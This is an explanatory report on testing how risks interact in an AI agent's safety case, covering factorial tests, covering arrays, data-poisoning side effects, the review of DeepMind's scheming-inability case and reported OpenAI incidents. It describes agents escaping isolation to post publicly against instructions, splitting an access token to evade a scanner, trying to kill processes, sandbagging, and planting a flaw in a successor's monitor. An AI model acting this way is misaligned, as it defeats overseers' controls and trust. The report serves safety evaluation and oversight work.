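The number nine comes from assuming that, if important routes remain, each session has a 30% chance of finding one. Two sessions in a row would then find nothing 49% of the time (0.7²), which is too often to justify stopping after two, while nine in a row would find nothing only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which is why the people should change between sessions. The 30% is also an assumption, and it can be far too high for some routes. For example, sessions without a virologist have almost no chance of finding a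 route that only a virologist would recognise.

A reviewer could therefore ask who attended, why the company chose 30%, and whether it wrote the rule before or after the team ran out of time. A company can also meet its rule on paper by filling empty cells with "not applicable". The reviewer can test for this by choosing a few of those cells and spending an hour on each with an outside specialist. If they find a serious route, the company should reopen the list instead of just adding the route.

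Using the rules for setting priorities, the company might pick four candidates from the matrix to test first: the stolen protocol, deliberate failure in both the biology and cyber tests, refusal training that leaves the monitor less to read, and a disguised request that gets past both the refusal training and the monitor. The company would keep the other entries on file, each with an owner and a reason for waiting.

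## Testing for interactions

The invented company has picked four interactions to test, but its existing tests can't show whether any of them occurs. An interaction appears only when two conditions change together, and each team changed one condition at a time while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed.

Suppose the misalignment team wants to know how often the agent takes a harmful action, such as breaking into a server that its task doesn't involve. The team suspects that hostile users and long unsupervised tasks both affect the rate. The agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs on short tasks from honest users, 3% on short tasks from hostile users, and 4% on long unsupervised tasks from honest users. These results don't determine the rate when a hostile user sets a long unsupervised task. It could be 2% or 60%, and more runs in the same three settings would not narrow the range.

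### A test with two factors

In a factorial design, the experimenter tests every combination of the conditions, which statisticians call factors. Ronald Fisher argued for such designs in the 1920s, when he worked on crop trials. Two factors that are each present or absent give four combinations, or cells. The team adds the missing cell, runs the agent 200 times in each, and gets these rates of harmful action:

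| | Short task | Long unsupervised task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 1% | 4% |
| Hostile user | 3% | 18% |

The hostile user alone adds 2 percentage points to the ordinary rate, and the long task alone adds 3. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6%. The observed rate is 12 points higher:

excess = both − user only − task only + neither = 18 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 12 points.

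The team could also expect the effects to multiply. The hostile user triples the ordinary rate and the long task quadruples it, so the predicted rate would be 1% × 3 × 4 = 12%. The observed rate is 1.5 times that.

All four rates are estimates, so the excess is less certain than any one of them. If p₁ to p₄ are the rates in the four cells, the 95% margin on the excess is

1.96 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / 200 ] ≈ 6.6 points.

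The excess is therefore probably between 5.4 and 18.6 points. The team can be fairly confident that adding underestimates the danger, but it can't say precisely by how much. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, and at these rates, a margin of one point would take about 8,600 runs in each cell.

### Fixing the scale before the test

The same 800 runs give much weaker evidence of an interaction on the multiplying scale. The 95% range for the ratio of 1.5 is about 0.3 to 8.7, mostly because the ordinary cell contains only two harmful actions. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds instead of rates and would also show no significant interaction here. If the team chose the scale after seeing the results, it could report either a clear interaction or none.

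The direction of the interaction can also depend on the scale. If the rate with both conditions had been 9%, it would have been 3 points above the adding prediction but only three-quarters of the multiplying one. A report using the adding scale could then conclude that the conditions make each other worse, while one using the multiplying scale could conclude that they partly cancel out.

The adding scale suits a decision about risk, because the company cares how many harmful actions will happen. If hostile users set the agent 10,000 long tasks, an excess of 12 points means 1,200 more harmful actions than expected from adding the separate effects. The excess is also less sensitive to grading errors than the ratio is. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, the measured excess falls only from 12 points to 11.8, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.0, because the false flags roughly triple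 the small ordinary rate.

The ratio is more useful for explaining an interaction. A long task gives the agent more chances to do harm. If it gives four times as many chances as a short task, and the chances are independent, a rate of 1% with ordinary users becomes 3.9%, and a rate of 3% with hostile users becomes 11.5%. Length alone could then account for most of what the team saw. The gap between 11.5% and 18% might have another cause, such as users wearing down the agent's refusals over many hours, but 200 runs per cell are too few to show that the gap is real. The 18% matters to the decision to sell the agent for long tasks, whatever its cause.

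### Ten factors in six runs

The company can name more than two conditions that might matter. Ten factors with two levels each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 200 runs of each would come to 204,800. Software testers have a cheaper method called a covering array, a short list of set-ups in which every combination of values of any two factors appears at least once. For ten two-level factors, six set-ups are enough:

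| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | – | on | on | on | – | – |
| Long task | – | on | on | – | on | – |
| Web access | – | on | on | – | – | on |
| Private documents | – | on | – | on | on | – |
| Memory between sessions | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| Other agents present | – | on | – | – | on | on |
| Monitor switched off | – | – | on | on | on | – |
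| Urgent deadline | – | – | on | on | – | on |
| Broken tool | – | – | on | – | on | on |
| Unusual language | – | – | – | on | on | on |

Every condition is off in set-up 1 and on in three of the other five set-ups, and no two conditions are on in the same three. Two different groups of three out of five must overlap, so every pair of conditions is on together in at least one set-up. Each group also contains a set-up that the other lacks, so each condition in a pair is on in at least one set-up where the other is off.

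*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that covering every triple takes 13 set-ups. The saving grows with the number of factors. With 34 two-level factors, there are about 17 billion combinations, but 33 set-ups cover every triple.

However, a covering array shows that something went wrong without showing which conditions caused it. Set-up 2 has six conditions on at once, so a harmful action could be caused by a single condition, any of the 15 pairs, or a group of three. The team would still need a factorial test of the most likely pairs to find the cause.

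### How many factors a software failure needs

Covering arrays are worth using only if failures rarely need many conditions at once. Richard Kuhn's group at NIST began collecting evidence on this in 1999. In Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, the new data came from 329 error reports on a large NASA system for scientific data. The later guide puts these beside figures for other software. The table gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with at most the stated number of conditions:

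| Software | One | Two | Three | Four | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 5 |

The collision-avoidance study used errors that researchers had planted, while the other failures occurred naturally. No failure needed more than six conditions. Testing all pairs would have found nearly all the medical device failures but little more than half of the planted errors. Kuhn and colleagues consider pairwise testing insufficient for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, and notes that even this doesn't guarantee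 finding every defect.

The figures cover only failures that somebody found and understood. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had records detailed enough for researchers to count the conditions each failure required. Failures that need five or six conditions are harder to reproduce, so they may be more common among the other 233. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent across very different programs, so it is a reasonable guide for conventional software.

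### Why this carries over poorly to AI models

An ordinary program usually gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so one run of a faulty combination is enough to reveal the fault. A language model's output varies between runs, so if a combination leads to harm 18% of the time, a single run will miss it 82% of the time. The company would need 16 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action, and 299 runs if the rate were 1%.

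The team also has to estimate a rate of harm for each set-up, because the agent sometimes causes harm in ordinary conditions and seeing one harmful action isn't enough. At 200 runs per set-up, covering all pairs of the ten factors takes 1,200 runs, and covering all triples takes 2,600. That is still far fewer than the 204,800 needed to test every combination, but many more than the six or 13 runs that make the method attractive.

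Someone also has to judge whether each result is correct, which Kuhn and colleagues call the oracle problem. A thousand test inputs are of little use if nobody knows what the correct outputs are. A crash is easy to recognise, but it may take an expert to spot a harmful action in a ten-hour record of an agent's work.

There is also little reason to expect a limit of six interacting factors in a model. Most decision points in ordinary code depend on only a few variables. The NIST guide reports that of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved three or fewer. A neural network has no such statements, and any part of a long prompt can affect its answer. "Hostile user" is also hard to treat as a factor with two values, because it covers thousands of people and approaches. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that covering combinations may work less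 well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and an agent's work is a long sequence of events.

The method suits the software around the model better. Permissions, network settings and the isolated machine behave much like the systems in the NIST data. The company could, with little effort, test every combination of three or four such settings for a way out to the internet. OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026 through a flaw in a shared internal service, so these tests would be useful even if the company learned nothing from them about the model's behaviour.

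### Retesting every objective after a change

Testing for side effects requires a different comparison, between the agent before and after a change. Whenever the company adds a safeguard or more training, it should rerun the tests for all its objectives on both versions, with the same tasks, tools and graders. Reusing earlier scores for the old version would save money, but any improvement in the tools since then could look like an effect of the change.

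Small changes are easy to miss. If refusal training raises the rate of harmful actions from 1% to 3%, 200 runs of each version give a margin of error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2-point rise. The company needs about 760 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Researchers in machine-learning security have studied side effects of this sort mostly in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveyed the effects of seven defences on eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. For example, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it, also makes it easier for an attacker to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Nobody had studied 14 of the 56 pairings of a defence with a risk.

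Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these effects. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. They measure memorisation as how much including a record in the training data raises the chance that the model labels it correctly. They list factors that influence one or both, such as the number of training records and the size of the model. If a defence pushes a factor in the direction that makes an attack easier, they predict a higher risk from that attack, and if it pushes the other way, a lower one.

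When several factors point in different directions, an expert has to decide which one dominates, so the method can be made to fit many outcomes. Its agreement with published results is also weak support, since the factors came from much the same literature. The better evidence comes from two predictions about pairings that nobody had studied. Duddu and colleagues tested both on small networks that use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000:

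- They predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. With ten attributes per person, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, so the attack got worse. With 20 or 30 attributes the training made almost no difference, as they had also predicted.
- They predicted that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would reveal facts about its training data. An attacker tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the records. With the 15 most relevant attributes and one type of explanation, the attacker was right 81% of the time. With 35 attributes the success rate was about 50%, no better than guessing.

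Both predictions held, but Duddu and colleagues chose these two pairings partly because they already had the code. They also say their framework suggests correlation, not causation.

### What the Amulet library measures

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library for running such comparisons. A user trains a model with and without a defence, attacks both versions, and compares the results. The library computes a suitable measure for each risk, such as the share of attacks that succeed or how accurately an attacker guesses a hidden attribute.

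Most of its results concern small image and census models, but one concerns a language model with three billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers trained to judge whether a film review is positive. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training examples by inserting a meaningless trigger word and giving the example the label an attacker would want. If the attack works, any review with the trigger gets that label. The defence was differentially private training, which limits how much the model can learn from any single example. Its purpose is to protect privacy, so any effect on poisoning is a side effect:

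| Poisoned examples | Attack success, no defence | With strict privacy | With looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

A company that tested privacy training against only 67 poisoned examples would conclude that it nearly eliminates the attack, while one that tested it against only 3,367 would conclude that it hardly helps. Waheed and colleagues explain that limiting each example's influence does little once thousands of examples push the model the same way. The strict setting also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by about six to eight points. Before-and-after tests should therefore try a change at several strengths and against both weak and strong attacks.

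The results also vary from one training run to the next. In another set of five undefended models, each trained with six poisoned examples, the attack's success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%. Running one trained model thousands of times doesn't measure this variation. A safety case about a single finished model doesn't need to measure it, since customers will use only that model. But to claim that a training step is harmless in general, the company would have to train several models with the step and several without it. It might be able to afford that for a short final stage of training, but hardly for a whole frontier model.

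Waheed and colleagues generally treat a change of less than five percentage points in their image and census experiments as normal variation. The invented company can't use that rule, because a rise in harmful actions from 1% to 4% would then count as normal variation. Amulet also can't yet combine two defences that both work during training, such as adversarial and private training.

### From small classifiers to large language models

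These studies are good evidence that side effects are common and depend on details, but they can't show which side effects a large language model will have. A census classifier has no refusals to weaken and takes no actions. Even the Llama experiment used the model only to sort reviews into two groups, not to hold a conversation.

The conjecture about memorisation probably carries over to some risks. Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, and Duddu and colleagues expect the size of the model and of the training set to matter there too. The conjecture is much less convincing for emergent misalignment. A model that praises Nazis after being trained on flawed code has extended a narrow lesson to unrelated questions, which looks more like generalising too widely than memorising examples.

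### Testing the whole system

The stolen protocol scenario requires three things at once, so a two-factor test may miss it. The company could test the whole route instead. It would build a copy of a university network, put a protocol for a harmless organism on a poorly protected server, and give a tester the agent exactly as customers get it. The tester would ask for the document and then for help with the failing procedure. The company would count how often the agent gets the protocol, how often the monitor intervenes, and how often biologists judge the final advice good enough to act on.

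Such a trial takes weeks to build, and each attempt takes hours of expert time, so the company can't run one for every candidate. A trial would be hard to justify for a pair that an ordinary factorial test can cover. It is easier to justify when a serious route has three or more steps that belong to different teams, when several parts of the agent have changed at once, or when the company is about to give the agent much wider access.

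A whole-system trial catches interactions that nobody listed, as long as they affect the route under test, but it is much less useful for explaining the result. Suppose the route fails in all 40 attempts. The agent may have refused the theft, the monitor may have stopped it, or the agent may have stolen the protocol and misunderstood it. The cause matters because a slightly better model could overcome a misunderstanding, while the monitor might keep working. Forty failures are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

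The company can learn more by varying the trial. It can give the agent the protocol at the start to find out whether biology is the obstacle, or switch the monitor off to find out how much depends on the monitor. Each variation brings the trial closer to a factorial test but makes it more expensive and more dangerous. An agent with its monitor off on a realistic network may look for a way onto the real one, as OpenAI's agents did.

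### False alarms from many comparisons

A company that tests enough pairs of factors for interactions will get false positives. Ten factors make 45 pairs. If no pair interacts and the company tests each at the usual 5% level, it should expect about two false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each pair is then tested at about 0.1%, and the margin on the excess in the two-factor example grows from 6.6 points to about 10.9. An excess of 12 points would still count as an interaction, but an excess of 10 points would not, even though it would be reckless to ignore.

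That trade-off suits a scientist who wants to avoid publishing a false finding better than it suits a safety team, because a missed interaction could kill people, while a false alarm only means running another test. The team could instead screen all 45 pairs at the 5% significance level and retest any flagged pairs with new runs. Only about one in 20 false alarms would be flagged again.

Retesting also misses some real interactions. With 200 runs a cell, a test would detect a true excess of 6 points only about half the time, so two tests would both detect it only about a quarter of the time. The second test therefore needs more runs than the first. If the result is still inconclusive, the company should keep the interaction on its list. Reviewers also need to know how many pairs the team tested, because one alarm out of three pairs deserves more attention than one out of 45.

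### Interactions too rare to see

The events in the company's top claim are far rarer than those in these examples. Suppose two conditions together raise the chance of a severe action from one in a million runs to one in 10,000. Despite this hundredfold increase, a test of 200 runs would almost certainly produce no severe actions, and a test of 10,000 runs would still produce none more than a third of the time.

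The company can count milder events that tend to come before the severe one, such as attempts to open files outside the task. These are common enough to compare between cells, but the company then has to argue that they lead to harm and that suppressing them wouldn't just hide the warning. It can also have red teamers search for the rare combination. Finding it would show that it exists, but because the red teamers were looking for it, their success rate is a poor estimate of how often customers would run into it.

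The team can also measure the route in stages, starting the agent at each stage and estimating its success rate from a few hundred runs. If the agent reaches the university's server in 2% of runs, gets the protocol past the monitor in 5% of those, and gives dangerous advice in 10% of the runs that remain, the whole route succeeds in 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 of runs, or one in 10,000. This works only if each starting point resembles one the agent would reach by itself. An agent that receives the protocol from a tester may assume it has permission to use it, and may behave differently from one that has just broken into a server to get it.

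## Recording the interactions and having the case reviewed

Once the invented company has tested an interaction, it needs to record the result where a reviewer of the whole case will look. If the biologists file it with their own results, it will again be treated as part of a single objective. The company therefore keeps a register with an entry for each interaction, next to the side claim, which is the claim that the objectives together establish the top claim.

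The main part of an entry is its defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if true. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. "A customer could have the agent steal a protocol" rebuts the side claim. "The agent recognised the test" only undercuts a test result, so the side claim may still be true. The company usually has to change the agent or its safeguards to answer a rebutting defeater, while better evidence may be enough to answer an undercutting one.

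### The entry for the stolen protocol

Suppose the company has changed its monitor since the earlier tests. The monitor now stops any download from a server that the customer has not listed, however minor the document. The entry might then look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Side claim | If the three objectives hold for the agent as sold, and the interactions in the register add less than 0.03 percentage points, the probability of severe harm over the year is below 0.1% |
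| Interaction | The agent takes a laboratory protocol from a poorly protected server and uses it to solve a problem it could not solve alone |
| Parts involved | Biology, cyberattack, the monitor |
| Defeater 1 | Customers can still get documents past the monitor |
| Evidence on 1 | Eight testers each had a week to extract a protocol from a copy of a university network, and two succeeded |
| Defeater 2 | With a protocol, the agent is much better at biology than its score of 38% suggests |
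| Evidence on 2 | Biologists supplied the protocols and repeated their 200 questions; the agent scored 46%, against a threshold of 50% |
| Defeater 3 | The agent recognised the tests and held back |
| Evidence on 3 | None yet |
| Estimated risk | 1% × 60% × 4% = 0.024% a year |
| Remaining doubt | The 1% and 4% are expert guesses; the 46% has a margin of about 7 points, so the true score could be above the threshold; defeater 3 is open |
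| Owner | Head of system safety, who is responsible for no single objective and can delay a release |
| Reopen when | The agent gets a new tool or further training; anyone relaxes the monitor's rule; the score with protocols reaches 50%; a log shows a download from an unlisted server |

The 1% is the company's earlier estimate of the chance that someone who wants to grow a pathogen gets a useful protocol through the agent, and the 4% is the chance that severe harm follows. The new rule should reduce the 1%. Two of the eight testers succeeded, which suggests that a quarter of such people still would, but with so few testers the true share could be as high as 60%, so the company uses that figure. Adding 0.024% to the 0.07% for the three objectives gives 0.094%, just inside the limit.

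A second entry covers deliberate underperformance in the cyber test. If the company puts the chance of that at 1%, the entry adds about 0.02 percentage points. Either entry alone would keep the total within the limit, but together they bring it to about 0.114%, and the side claim fails. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the register as a whole.

The entry's owner should not also be responsible for one of the objectives. Otherwise, the head of biology could close the entry because theft is a cyber matter, or the head of cyber could close it because the theft was minor. The owner also needs the authority to stop a release. In Mylius's shutdown scenario, the security staff saw the problem but could not overrule the research managers.

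The events that reopen an entry must be observable, such as a score of 50%. If the event is "the agent becomes much more capable", people can disagree about whether it has happened.

### Authors who confirm what they believe

The company wrote this entry about its own product. It chose the testers, gave them a week and decided which doubts to list. Leveson objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. The Nimrod's safety case failed in much this way. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

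Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger, but reply that authors can write the opposing case themselves, independent reviewers can examine the argument, and publication lets anyone else do the same. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built the search for doubts into a method called Assurance 2.0. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. A developer may leave a doubt in place only after someone has assessed, communicated and accepted its risk. The invented company's entry does not meet this standard, because nobody has assessed the third defeater.

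Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to set out the "theories" behind their argument. Each theory is a self-contained account of why a method of assurance works and under what conditions, so that a reviewer can check whether those conditions hold.

### Six reviewers and Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind explained what it meant by its top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield was one of the six reviewers, so the review is better evidence about the safety case than about Assurance 2.0.

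Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, to keep the group from settling on the first ideas anyone voiced. The team then examined the scope, modelled the system and worked out how harm could occur. Two members went through every step of the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.

Google DeepMind's framework tested for dangerous capabilities in three categories: misuse, AI research and misalignment. It did not cover combinations of these, such as misuse together with misalignment. The reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, could not tell whether the safety case was meant to include a person misusing a model that was also scheming. The invented company would have the same gap if it divided its risks by source, treating a malicious customer and an agent that exceeds its instructions as separate risks.

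Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear how far "internal deployment" extended. It could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A fault in an agent that edits code for Android could affect far more people than a fault in one that helps a research team.

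The case also lacked an account of what would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues thought this especially serious because the case relies partly on the AI lacking situational awareness, an ability the developer is working to increase since it makes a product more useful.

### Harm that takes two models

The reviewers worked out their own routes to harm and found two classes. In a harm-materialisation pathway, a model causes severe harm directly, either by acting on its own or because human error has left it operating under unsafe conditions. In a precursor pathway, a current model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits this. This can happen without any intent on the first model's part, for example if staff come to rely on it and stop checking its work.

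Precursor pathways are one kind of interaction that a company could easily miss if it writes a separate safety case for each model. Suppose the invented agent helps write the monitor for its successor and leaves a flaw in it. The agent has caused no severe harm, so its own case still holds, and the successor's case assumes the monitor works. To catch the flaw, the company would have to list the tools that earlier models helped build and check which claims now depend on them.

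The reviewers also challenged the case's central theory, that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. To test it, they looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

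Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents. Google DeepMind was concerned with sabotage, which supervisors might notice more easily than accidents. Even so, the CrowdStrike example weakens the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If one honest mistake can get past the controls and do that much damage, a deliberate change that looks like a mistake might get past them too. A saboteur who needs to succeed only once also doesn't need the skill to stay hidden for months.

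Google DeepMind described its support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. To support the need for situational awareness, the case cited expert consensus and two sources. Barrett and colleagues thought these showed that the ability matters for safety, but not that "basic" was the right threshold.

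### How strongly the tests supported the claims

The reviewers judged the test results by how much more likely they would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They used five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judgement |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
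| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |

The safety case depends on the claims about deployment. Better scores on the same tasks would do little to support those claims, because the weakness is in the inference from the tasks to the deployed system.

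Barrett and colleagues did not put numbers on these judgements, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the results were not directly useful. They recommend it only if time permits.

### The three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case does not justify deployment. A developer can answer separate defeaters one at a time and call each one minor, but this is harder when a counter-case combines related defeaters into a single argument.

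In the first counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argued that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and that the tests were too narrow and too similar. They also argued that tests record behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. They concluded that behavioural tests alone are not enough for a high-stakes decision when nobody can inspect the model's workings.

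The second targeted human oversight. An AI system works faster than an employee and can produce more than people can review. Its copies also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, which a thousand employees are unlikely to do. Reviewers may trust the system too readily, tire of alerts, run short of time or be manipulated by what the model writes. Several of these problems could occur together on a busy day, so adding a second human reviewer may help less than the company expects.

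In the third, the reviewers objected to relying only on "product assurance", meaning evidence about the model itself. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation develops the product and manages its safety. OpenAI's staff let a cyber test continue after the security alert of June 2026, and no test of the model would have measured how staff respond to alerts.

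### What the reviewers could not see

Barrett and colleagues did not have Google DeepMind's hazard analysis, its model of the system or its assessment of how much rigour the decision required, and could not tell whether these documents existed. The company may therefore have done some of the work they listed as missing, but not published it.

They also could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if the case was research, since few research papers include a full hazard log. Barrett and colleagues praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field.

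The stricter standard still seems fair for the main conclusion. Google DeepMind later relied on the same kind of test to judge that Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to deceive was tolerable, so the argument influenced how the company interpreted a real model. The finding about combinations doesn't depend on the standard, because even a research case has to make clear which risks it covers.

### Whether review answers the objection

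The reviewers raised doubts that were not in the original case, which is good evidence that outsiders help. But the review was slow. Google DeepMind had limited its conclusion to immediate successors within four months of May 2025, so even a three-month review would have left one month to act on it. This one appeared about 11 months after the case, when the company had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. That would have saved them time, but the developer would have had to produce those documents quickly.

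Reviewers can also be biased. The six reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, and people with that aim will find something wrong with almost any case. The number of defeaters is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the system is, and a developer needs the chance to reply. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers decide for themselves what the main routes to harm and the weakest points are before reading the developer's answers, so that the developer's list doesn't limit theirs.

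Publication made the exercise possible, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that criticism may discourage other companies from publishing. For evidence that must stay secret, they propose that developers say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The invented company could reasonably publish the stolen-protocol entry but show the biology questions only to reviewers.

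### The inability argument as one component

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four others returned to the Google DeepMind case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier coding agent to write its product code. They started from one risk pathway, scheming by the agent, and treated Google DeepMind's argument as a possible component of RobotCorp's safety case.

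This fixes some of what the review criticised. The reader knows who uses the agent, for what, and who could get hurt. The wider case also drops the justification for human oversight inherited from Google DeepMind and develops a separate argument about overseeing code. That argument has to address three issues that would not come up in a test of the model alone: the time between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim still applies, and code already inside robots that customers own.

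The scenario follows only scheming, so the gap between risk categories remains. Covering an employee who deliberately used a scheming agent to sabotage the robots would require another pathway. RobotCorp would also struggle to obtain its component in practice, since frontier developers do not currently supply customers with safety cases for this purpose.

The work mainly concerns whether the decision-maker understands the case. Developers work under time pressure, and AI systems can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands the argument. To address this, the work proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis justifies the argument, including any "felicitous falsehoods", philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand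 the matter well enough, supports that claim by showing that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and lists what they do not understand.

The invented company could use both. Assuming that the three safeguards fail independently is a simplification, and it is no longer close enough once a shared cause makes joint failure 40 times as likely. The company could also ask the executive who approves the agent to predict how the total would change if sales staff persuaded the monitoring team to drop the new download rule. Without the rule, the stolen-protocol route returns to 0.04%, bringing the total to 0.11% before counting the second entry. If the executive can't work that out from the register, they are not ready to approve the agent.

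There is little evidence for the proposal so far. The team analysed its scenarios through role play and devised tests of understanding, but has not tried those tests on real decision-makers.

### How failures become tests

Some interactions will appear only after people start using the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a case. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model did things that no existing test had covered.

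In one instance, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, whereas earlier models had given up, and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Nothing dangerous leaked, but a leak of a more sensitive result would have been just as hard to undo.

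In another instance, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and a monitor that judges single actions can miss their combined effect. The same weakness let the invented agent's theft through.

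OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained it to do better. It also built a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then.

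The replay has limits that OpenAI partly acknowledges. A model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay that shows no failure may mean only that the model did nothing wrong that time. Once a company trains a model on failures from incidents, a good score on them may show only that the model has learned those examples. The invented company should reserve some incidents for testing only.

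Mowshowitz raised a broader objection in *openai shares some alignment problems*, writing that a developer who fixes one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". His worry applies most to narrow repairs, such as updating the scanner to recognise a token split in two. Monitoring whole sessions covers a much wider class of failures, but it still depends on the monitor identifying what the agent is trying to do.

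OpenAI has since described several other ways to find failures. A post on its alignment blog proposes having a model study how users react, because people often show that something has gone wrong without realising it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, included six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months, which other developers could turn into their own tests. In December, *How we measure alignment* (2026) assigned fixed tests to known risks and added monitoring and adversarial audits.

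### Replaying the Hugging Face record

OpenAI did not use the monitoring it developed for its long-running model in every setting. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the cyber test that July during which agents began the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. What OpenAI had learned from internal use had not reached the team running evaluations. The company's expanded system now covers every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as Astra, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports.

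On 29 October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI described this system and the results of replaying the record of the incident through it. According to Business Today, in the replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

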